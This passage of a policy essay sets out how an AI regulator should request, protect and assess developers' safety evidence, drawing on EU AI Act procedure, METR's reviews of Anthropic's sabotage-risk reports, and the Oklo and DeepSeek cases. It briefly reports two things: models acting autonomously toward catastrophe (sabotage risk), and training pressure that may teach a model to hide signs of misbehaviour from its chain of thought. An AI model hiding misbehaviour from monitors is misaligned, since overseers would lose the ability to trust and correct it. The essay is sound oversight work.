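A developer that will not share the logs should say which passages are sensitive, who must not see them, and what harm would follow if those people saw them. Developers will often be worried about competitors or the public, in which case the regulator should still get the logs and keep them confidential. If the developer rejects every reasonable way of sharing them, the regulator can treat that as a refusal to answer. Stalling gains the developer little, because the European Commission has five years to impose a fine and each request for information restarts that period, usually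 up to a total of ten years.

A developer that is not allowed to share the logs should name the law or contract, quote the relevant clause, and say who could lift the restriction and whether it has asked them. A contract is usually a weaker reason than national security law, because a company can't normally sign away a legal duty, and the contractor may agree to the disclosure. The EU Code allows a developer to redact a Model Report on national security grounds. If the developer relies on national security law, the regulator may have to approach the government concerned. In the meantime, the developer can probably send part of the answer, such as the time and outcome of each attempt without the text that the contractor's tools produced.

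If the developer does not have the information, discussing secure ways to share it would waste a round of questions. The regulator needs the developer to state that no record exists and to provide a plan for filling the gap.

### The confidentiality duty in Article 78

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the authorities that enforce the Act to protect the confidential information they obtain. Recital 167, which explains the duty, lists interests to protect, including intellectual property, trade secrets, national security and the effective implementation of the Act.

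Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, argued in *Secrecy Without Oversight* (2025) that Article 78 favours companies too much. He said that authorities may request only "strictly necessary" data, while a company can delay them just by asserting that something is a trade secret, and that the article has no procedure for settling such disputes.

He had a point about the procedure, but nothing he quotes from Article 78 lets a developer refuse to answer. A regulator can also meet a strict necessity test if it has written down which decision depends on the logs.

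Gauci's best evidence, the February 2025 decision in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, weakens the companies' position further. A credit scoring company had cited commercial secrecy when it refused to explain an automated decision to the person it affected. According to Gauci, the Court of Justice held that a trade secret does not automatically justify a refusal, and that an authority or court, not the company, must decide what the law protects. The case was about data protection, so it doesn't settle what happens under the AI Act. But a company has less reason to withhold information from a regulator that must keep it secret than from the person in that case, who was free to repeat it.

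### Who else can read the file?

Developers may also worry about what happens to their secrets once the regulator has them. Articles 8 and 9 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 deal with this for proceedings that may end in a fine.

Suppose the Commission opens proceedings against one developer and has a rival's test logs in its file. Under Article 8, the accused developer can't see the file until the Commission sends its preliminary findings. The developer then receives every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets redacted.

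A limited number of lawyers, economists and technical experts from outside the developer can normally read the whole file without redactions, either electronically or at the Commission's premises. The developer has to name them in advance. They may not show the documents to anyone who hasn't signed the same terms. Until three years after the investigation ends, an adviser who takes a job with the developer or one of its competitors must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from these advisers, if the likely harm to the company that supplied it outweighs the document's value to the defence.

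Under Article 9, the Commission may set a deadline for a company claiming secrecy to justify its claim for each document or part of a document, supply a redacted version, and briefly describe each redaction. If the company fails to do so, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, or finds that an overriding interest requires disclosure, the company has a week to object. The Commission can then issue a reasoned decision, but must wait at least another week before disclosing anything.

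These redactions protect secrets from other readers, but the Commission still sees the full text. A developer that cites Article 9 to justify sending only redacted logs has misread the article.

Article 9 provides some of the procedure that Gauci found missing a year earlier. He had proposed giving companies 30 days to justify a claim of secrecy, after which the authority would automatically see the material in a secure setting. Article 9 sets no fixed period, but its penalty is harsher because the information can lose its protection altogether. Neither article governs a first request for information, which usually comes before any proceedings, but the AI Office can use the same method by asking in its first letter for a full version and a redacted one, with a reason for each redaction.

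### Five ways to share a secret

| Method | What the regulator can verify | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction with reasons | Everything still visible, and how much is hidden | That the hidden passages contain what the developer describes |
| Inspection on the developer's premises | Original records in the systems that produced them, including files the inspectors choose | That nobody removed anything beforehand |
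| Secure reading room | The full text, which reviewers can reread and compare with other documents | That the developer supplied complete and genuine copies |
| Independent expert who reports conclusions | The expert's reasoning, as far as the report sets it out | The expert's skill, independence and access |
| Signed statement by a responsible officer | Who is accountable for the answer | The answer itself |

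The right method depends on the question. If the reviewer wants to know how long the second tester worked, redacted logs are enough, because the developer can hide the text of the attacks and leave the times visible. But the reviewer has to read the model's responses to check whether the developer scored the attempts correctly, so redacted logs are not enough for that.

An inspection would allow this without any copy leaving the building. An inspector can also ask an engineer to search the logs by date, which might reveal attempts the developer never reported. For a model, though, the AI Office would probably need the developer's consent or a formal evaluation, since its power to inspect premises covers only AI systems. The inspectors would also leave with only their notes, which may not satisfy a court. To solve this, the developer could keep the files and give the regulator a digital fingerprint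 of each, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

A reading room is better for long documents that several reviewers need to compare. The regulator can provide computers with no internet connection and forbid copying. Gauci wants national authorities to build such rooms. He cites the European Securities and Markets Authority as a model, because its experts can examine trading algorithms this way. But the regulator then has a copy to protect.

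An independent expert is useful when few people could judge the material, such as the source code of the developer's filters. The regulator should put its question in writing and ask the expert to report the reasons for their conclusion and anything the developer did not show them. Before appointing an expert to evaluate a model, the European Commission must assess the expert's information security, and it can end the appointment if the expert fails to keep secrets safe. The regulator will find it hard to ask follow-up questions about material that only the expert has seen.

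A signed statement is weak evidence on its own, but it can cover claims that the other methods don't verify. For example, the red team's manager could sign a statement that the logs in the reading room are complete. If the Commission closes proceedings because of a statement that turns out to be misleading, it can reopen them and fine the developer.

The regulator should choose the method that answers its question while exposing the least material, and should record what it had to take on trust.

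### How METR handled Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic has published reports on sabotage risk, the risk that its models will act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR reviewed them after reading the unredacted text. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considers what the redactions covered, whether Anthropic's stated reasons for them were sound, whether they balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether any hidden passage affected METR's disagreements with the report.

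The redactions were small and mostly concerned technical details of training. Anthropic marked each one where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, so readers could be confident that nothing else had been cut.

An important part of the hidden text explained how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between two models, and METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this explanation for the public. According to the final report, METR had received an estimate of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model, adjusted for better algorithms. METR agreed that the estimate itself should stay hidden, so the public had to trust METR's account. METR had to trust Anthropic for the figure because it could not verify it directly.

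METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6, assessed five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of these contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic's reason for the fifth was public safety, and METR would have added operational security. METR considered all five justified overall, but thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. A reviewer who saw only the labels could not have made these judgments.

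Marked redactions also don't show everything a developer has left out. Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 report, and METR did not assess whether those answers belonged in the public version. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic had no specific redactions for METR to assess, but METR again had access to non-public evidence.

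METR did this work by agreement with the company, which limited its independence. Anthropic could veto publication of the Opus 4.6 review. It did not do so, but METR reworded one minor point to reveal less. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could redact or anonymise information about themselves, or leave the project without an announcement. METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. It also said it set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies.

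A regulator that can compel answers doesn't have to accept such terms. It should appoint experts under its own contract, and that contract should let the developer ask to hide passages from the public but not from the regulator.

### When nobody knows

"We do not have this information" can mean that nobody ran the test, that someone ran it but didn't keep the results, or that the person replying didn't search thoroughly.

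METR found a case of insufficient checking in its 2025 review. It had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, several worded as "no known reason" to expect a problem. One concerned the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. If training puts pressure on that reasoning, the model may learn to keep signs of misbehaviour out of it. According to METR, Anthropic at first indicated that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer may have been sincere, but the reliability of a company's statement that it knows of no problem depends on how thoroughly it has looked for one.

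METR also arranged to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It completed only one interview before publication and found no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak evidence, but the method takes little effort, and a regulator could use it by asking to speak to the second tester.

The invented developer's reply about the missing logs calls for a follow-up like this:

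> On 12 March you told us that you cannot provide the second tester's session logs. We need them to judge how much her failed attempts show about your safeguards. Please tell us whether the logs ever existed. If they did not, or if you no longer have them, please send us a statement confirming this and explaining why. It should list the systems you searched, the periods and search terms you used, and the people you asked, including the tester. Please also list any records that could partly replace the logs, such as her notes or the usage records of the model she attacked. If these do not show how long she worked and what she tried, please include a plan for repeating her attempts on the release version, with dates for the start, a progress report and the results, and the name of the person in charge. The head of your testing team should sign the statement and the plan. A truthful statement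 that no record exists, with the details above, will answer our question about the logs. Please reply by 26 March. If we have no answer by then, we will disregard the second tester's attempts.

A list of searches lets the reviewer notice a place the developer missed, such as usage records that a different team keeps. If the developer looked only in one shared folder, its statement that the information does not exist means very little. The dates in the plan let the regulator check progress before the final deadline, as in the resolution plans that British nuclear regulators require.

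A developer that needs more time to search should say so early. The European Commission can extend a deadline if the developer gives reasons before the deadline passes, but it must first consider whether the extension would harm the investigation.

Accepting "no record exists" as an answer need not reward developers for keeping poor records, because it settles only whether the records exist. The doubt about the second tester remains, and her attempts count for less because nobody can check them. If the law required the developer to keep the record, its absence may also be a breach. The regulator should still treat an honest admission more leniently than a bluff, because otherwise developers will learn to hide missing records.

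### Does the regulator become a target for thieves?

A regulator that collects attack logs and filter designs from dozens of developers gives thieves a single place to look for them. In May 2026, Politico asked the European Commission how it would protect any access it gained to frontier models. The Decoder reports that a Commission spokesman promised the necessary precautions but gave no specifics. The law firm Mishcon de Reya has accused EU institutions of being unable to protect the data they collect, but in a campaign about tax and company registers, not AI.

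METR's experience shows that even a careful reviewer faces this danger. In February, METR (2026) described how it protects developers' secrets. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, refers to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers working on an evaluation see the model's output.

The following month, attackers stole one of METR's API keys, a credential that lets software use a model, and used about $600,000 in credits over three weeks. METR (2026) explains that the key gave access only to public models. A researcher with no access to sensitive material had left it on a personal cloud server, behind a login check that failed without warning.

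In May, attackers who may have been seeking access to frontier models probed METR's systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into giving up their credentials. Around the same time, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer exposed a database. The database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but it held some output from sensitive models. An independent security researcher reported the bug, and METR believes the attackers never exploited it.

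In both incidents, the weak point was outside the place where METR meant to keep its secrets. METR has since separated its public websites from its internal systems, hired a security lead and expanded its monitoring. A regulator needs similar measures. It also needs to track every copy of the secret information it holds, including extracts in emails and draft findings.

A regulator can do most of its work without holding the most dangerous material. Secrets can be stolen from developers too, but a second copy still adds risk. The times and outcomes of 40 attempts are of little use to a thief, so the regulator can keep them. Reviewers can read the text of a working attack in a secure room or on the developer's premises. The model's weights and any instructions that would help someone build a biological weapon should normally stay with the developer.

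The regulator should publish its rules for handling secrets before it sends its first request. The rules should cover who may read the material, when the regulator will delete it, and how soon the regulator will tell the developer about a breach.

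## How should a deficiency finding be written, and what follows from it?

In a deficiency finding, the regulator states what it has concluded from the developer's answers to its requests for information. A developer can satisfy a request by sending a record, but after a finding it has to fix the problem or show that the regulator is wrong. The regulator may also use the finding to justify restricting the product, so it should write the finding for readers who never saw the correspondence, such as a judge.

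### The parts of a finding

A finding needs six parts:

1. the claim, in the developer's own words
2. what the regulator asked and what the developer replied, with dates
3. what is still missing
4. the conclusion and the reasons for it
5. how much the problem matters to the decision
6. what would cure it.

The dates show that the developer knew what the regulator wanted and had time to supply it. If the regulator can't fill in the second part of the finding, it probably should have sent another request before issuing one.

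The fourth part can have one of two outcomes. The regulator may record the claim as "not assessable" because it can't judge it, or it may judge that the evidence is against the claim. If 6 of 200 attempts on the release version succeed, as in the earlier example, the regulator has good grounds to reject the 1% claim, because a true rate of 1% would produce six or more successes less than 2% of the time. The developer would then have to improve its safeguards or make a weaker claim.

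For the fifth part, an AI regulator should grade each problem by its effect on the decision, which is whether it prevents the release, limits it, or only needs correcting. The regulator could start from the grades that NRC staff used for a draft application by Oklo, an American reactor company, but those measure how incomplete a file is. In NRC's *Report on Limited Scope Preapplication Readiness Assessment* (2025), category A is for required information that is absent, category B for points that need more support before staff can make a finding, and category C for other faults that could slow the review. An absent form could therefore be an A, while an unsupported figure that the whole safety argument depends on could be a B.

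The NRC's comments on the same draft include a good example of a cure. Oklo had written that an aircraft accident was "considered highly unlikely" at its site. According to the NRC's *Oklo COL Phase I Application Readiness Assessment Observations Report*, the company could either give the estimated number of crashes per year and explain how it calculated it, or show that a crash would do little harm. Staff also named a government standard that could help with the calculation.

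### A finding for the invented case

Suppose the developer answers only half of the regulator's first letter. It names the version that its two employees attacked and sends complete change records, but it supplies nothing about the employees' skill. The regulator asks again and gets the same answer. Its finding might read:

> In section 5.2 of your safety case, you claim that fewer than 1% of serious misuse attempts will succeed against the release version of your model. Your evidence is 40 failed attempts by two employees. On 20 February we asked what you had changed since those attempts, how experienced the employees were, and how long they had spent. On 12 March you named the version they attacked and sent us your change records. You have changed only the model's writing style since then, according to those records, so we accept the attempts as evidence about the release version. You described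 the employees only as "experienced members of staff". On 19 March we asked again for their previous experience, their instructions and their session logs, and on 2 April you replied that you had nothing to add. We still don't know how skilled they were or how long they spent, so, as we told you on 20 February, we are treating the attempts as the work of people without specialist experience who had little time. Failed attempts by such people are weak evidence about determined outsiders. Even if both employees were experts, 40 attempts would be too few to support a figure of 1%. We therefore cannot judge your claim, though we have not concluded that your safeguards are weak. The safeguards are your main reason for considering the model safe, so we cannot accept any release. If you send the missing records, we will reconsider a release to a small group of users. If you test the release version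 with at least 299 different methods, as set out in our letter of 19 March, we will reassess the full claim. We will reply within 15 working days of receiving either. If you think we have a fact wrong, you can tell us by 8 May.

The regulator gives the developer credit for the question it answered, and applies only the assumption that the regulator had announced in advance. It also offers two ways to fix the deficiency, each leading to a different decision, so the developer can judge the value of each. A poor finding would say that the developer "has failed to demonstrate the robustness of its safeguards". A reader couldn't tell from that whether the safeguards had failed a test, the test was too small, or the paperwork was late.

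### From a finding to a measure in the EU

The AI Act has no document called a deficiency finding, but the AI Office could use one to prepare a fine or a restriction on the model, each of which has its own procedure.

The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 describes how the Commission can fine a developer. Under Article 5, the Commission opens proceedings against the developer. It then sends preliminary findings, which set out what it thinks the developer did wrong. The regulation doesn't prescribe their structure, so the Commission could use the six parts above and add the duty that the developer has breached.

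Under Article 7, the developer then has at least 21 days to respond in up to 50 pages, not counting annexes that serve purely as evidence. Its response must be correct, complete and not misleading, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. If a developer held back its testers' records until this stage and then submitted them on time, the Commission would have to consider them but could still fine the developer for not supplying them when first asked.

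The Commission should check for technical faults before recording that a developer has not replied. Under the regulation, a file that won't open counts as not received, but the Commission must tell the sender and give them time to fix it.

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the proceedings. Under Article 6, it can reopen them if its decision rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, even if nobody lied. It can also reopen them if the developer breaks a binding commitment, if the measures the Commission requested don't work, or if the risk from the model changes significantly. A dated list of requests and replies will then show what the Commission knew when it closed the case.

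The Commission can order urgent interim measures before any of this, but only if there is both a prima facie breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage. A developer that ignores a request has arguably breached the Act, but the Commission needs other evidence of the risk, such as an incident or a dangerous test result. Article 5 sets no end date for interim measures, so the Commission should set one and say what evidence would lead it to lift them sooner.

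Article 93 covers measures other than fines. As Christoph summarises it, when the AI Office finds non-compliance or a serious systemic risk, it can require a developer to meet its obligations, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For the invented developer, this could mean running the larger test, adding a filter that works across conversations, or limiting access to vetted researchers.

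The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue first. If the developer offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it sees no need for further action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation by promising to change its behaviour, without a formal finding that it broke the law. Accepting commitments could be much faster than imposing a fine. But a promise to "strengthen red-teaming" would be nearly impossible to enforce, so the commitment, like the cure in a finding, should name the test, the version and the date.

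Formal proceedings are likely to be slow. After the EU's rules for very large online platforms took effect in August 2023, the Commission opened cases against X within months and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. Christoph notes that none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. An AI regulator therefore can't rely on fines to protect the public from a model that is already on sale.

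### Oklo's first application

The NRC denied Oklo's first reactor application in January 2022 because information was missing. The company had applied in March 2020 to build a small reactor called Aurora at Idaho National Laboratory. NRC staff immediately noticed large gaps in the application, but they tried a new two-step review instead of holding the application until Oklo filled them. They planned to spend five months on four basic questions and then set a schedule for everything else.

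Two of the four questions caused most of the trouble: what the worst credible accident was, and which parts of the plant counted as safety equipment. Oklo maintained that Aurora needed no such equipment to control the nuclear reaction, remove heat or contain radioactive material, and the NRC wanted to see the analysis behind that claim.

NRC's *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (2022) records what happened next. Staff sent formal requests in September 2020, and Oklo replied on 30 October. In November staff wrote that the answers had improved their understanding but were not detailed enough to plan the full review. Oklo asked for a pause in December. In July 2021 it submitted two reports on its methods, which staff considered conceptual, meaning another engineer could not have repeated the work. Staff listed five areas in one report and three in the other that needed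 more information, and held three meetings to explain them. Oklo sent revised reports in October, but staff found no substantive new information in them.

The NRC's denial letter to Oklo contains most of what a good finding needs. It gives the date of each exchange, explains why the two open questions affected the rest of the review, and tells Oklo that it could demand a hearing within 30 days. The denial was "without prejudice", so Oklo could apply again. The NRC also stated that it had made no finding about the safety of the design, and repeated this in its news release (NRC, 2022). The letter is weakest on how to cure the deficiencies, because it names the topics but leaves the eight areas to attachments that staff had emailed five months earlier.

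Oklo thought the NRC had communicated badly. Its chief executive, Jacob DeWitte, told Morning Consult that the agency had seemed enthusiastic at their last meeting, in November 2021. An article in DC Journal blamed an outdated approval process and said that the NRC had asked one round of questions, which Oklo answered on time. "One round" is defensible if it counts only the formal requests of September 2020, but it leaves out the audits, the meetings and the eight areas. A written warning that the October reports would be Oklo's last chance might have prevented this dispute. The NRC also bears some responsibility for accepting a file it knew was incomplete, though according to the NRC, Oklo's pause took up half the review.

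DeWitte expected a delay of a few months and still planned to start the reactor by 2025. But in March 2025 Oklo was preparing a new application, according to Camacho's *Nuclear startup Oklo returns to NRC after rare rejection* (2025). Nuclear News' *Oklo secures DOE PDSA approval* (2026) reports that the design also changed, from the 1.5-megawatt version Oklo first discussed with the NRC to the current one, which can produce up to 75 megawatts of electricity.

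In June 2026 the NRC was still asking for more information about Oklo's worst-case accident and quality assurance, according to the NRC's *Summary Report on Pre-Phase 2 Combined License Application Submittal Regulatory Audit* (2026). By then Oklo had turned to the US Department of Energy, which can authorise reactors for research and demonstration. That month the department approved Aurora's preliminary safety analysis, the third of four steps. World Nuclear News' *DOE approval milestone for Oklo reactor* (2026) reports that Oklo was still seeking an NRC licence for later commercial plants. In November the department cleared a separate Oklo test reactor in Texas for unrestricted operation.

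These approvals don't show that the 2020 file was good enough, because the Department of Energy reviewed a later design for a different purpose. Critics of the NRC could still cite them as proof that it had asked for too much. The two routes may now converge, because in October 2026 the NRC adopted a rule that lets applicants reuse data from the department's demonstration projects, while the NRC still judges the safety of the commercial plant itself (World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026)). An AI developer could also take a rejected safety case to a regulator in another country, and a precise finding would help that regulator ask for the same missing evidence.

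### The order against DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, went from a request to an order in two days. In January 2025 it asked the two Chinese companies that provide the DeepSeek chatbot which personal data they collected, from which sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they stored the data in China. Its press notice about the request, *IA*, warned of a possible risk to the data of millions of people in Italy.

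D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing* dates the request to 28 January and gives a 20-day deadline. The companies replied on 30 January that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. The Garante held that they did operate in Italy and judged the reply wholly insufficient, according to Garante privacy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The same day, it ordered the companies to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy and opened an investigation.

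Two days is very fast, but the Garante had good reasons not to wait. The companies had rejected its authority, so a second request would probably have brought the same answer, and people in Italy were already using the chatbot. The invented developer, by contrast, answered one question fully, so it may answer the other if the regulator explains the problem again.

Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) imposes a "definitive" restriction but reserves any further decision until the authority's investigation ends. This might leave a company unsure what it could still change. An AI regulator should state which parts of an order are final and what evidence could reverse the rest.

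The case is also an imperfect guide to AI safety. Under EU data protection law, a company must be able to show its legal basis for using personal data, so a company that can't name one has already broken that rule. A developer that can't produce its testers' logs, by contrast, may still have excellent safeguards.

### Does silence show danger?

A regulator can reasonably treat silence as a bad sign. The developer knows what is in its records and has every reason to send good ones, so if it sends nothing, the records are probably unfavourable. A regulator that ignores this rewards developers for hiding bad results.

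A developer's silence is weaker evidence of bad records when developers with good records also often stay silent. Suppose a regulator thinks that a set of records is equally likely to be good or bad, and that developers send bad records 30% of the time. If they send good records 90% of the time, the probability that a silent developer has bad records is 87.5% (0.35 ÷ 0.40). If secrecy, lost files or cautious lawyers mean that developers send good records only half the time, the probability falls to about 58% (0.35 ÷ 0.60), barely above the regulator's initial 50%.

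These percentages are made up, and no regulator is likely to know the real ones, but the calculation shows how a regulator can make silence more informative. If the regulator asks for a specific record, offers a secure way to share it and accepts "no record exists" as an answer, a developer with good records has few reasons not to reply. The regulator can infer very little from silence after a vague request with a short deadline.

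The main objection to inferring danger from silence is that a regulator can then stop looking for evidence. It could ask for more than any developer can supply and then treat each unanswered question as proof of a hidden hazard. Some developers also stay silent because they think the regulator has no power over them, as DeepSeek's companies did. Their silence reflects their view of the law and is not evidence about their product.

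The regulator can usually avoid inferring danger from missing information. The developer has to show that its system is safe, so an unsupported claim fails whether or not anyone suspects that the system is dangerous. The NRC denied Oklo's application on this basis without calling the reactor dangerous. The regulator should infer danger only when it knows that the missing record exists, the developer could have shared it safely, and the developer has given no credible reason for refusing. Even then, the inference should cover only what the record would have shown, as should the assumptions that the regulator states in its requests.

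### Should the regulator publish its findings?

Publishing a regulator's findings lets outsiders check what a company says about them. In 2025 Oklo announced that the NRC had identified "no significant gaps" that would hinder acceptance of its new application. In its published letter, the NRC said its staff had seen only one of an expected 24 chapters of the safety report, so they could not draw any conclusion about accepting the whole application. Both statements may be accurate, but an investor who read only Oklo's could easily have become too optimistic.

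Published findings also show other developers what the regulator expects and show customers which claims remain unsupported. Readers may also notice if the regulator treats a large company more gently than a small one.

Publishing findings carries risks, though. Attackers who read that nobody has tested requests spread over several conversations will know where to start. Journalists may report "we cannot judge this claim" as "regulator finds AI unsafe", and a small developer could lose customers over a missing log that it finds a week later. Developers that expect publicity may let their lawyers write every answer, which would make it harder for the regulator to learn about informal worries like the engineer's.

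Partial publication deals with most of these problems. The NRC produced a proprietary version of its comments on Oklo's draft and a public one with the sensitive passages left blank. An AI regulator could likewise publish the claim, its conclusion, how serious the deficiency is and, in general terms, what would cure it, while withholding the details of an attack until the developer has fixed the weakness. The EU's implementing regulation doesn't require the Commission to publish preliminary findings, but it lets the Commission ask companies to mark the business secrets in its decisions, which suggests that lawmakers expected other people to read those decisions.

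The regulator should show the developer the finding before publishing it and allow about a week to correct facts and mark confidential information. It can then publish the developer's response next to the finding. It should not wait for the developer to agree, because a developer whose model is already on sale would benefit from prolonging the dispute. When the developer fixes the deficiency, the regulator should mark the finding as closed but leave it online, since customers who bought the model earlier may need to know which claims were unsupported at the time.
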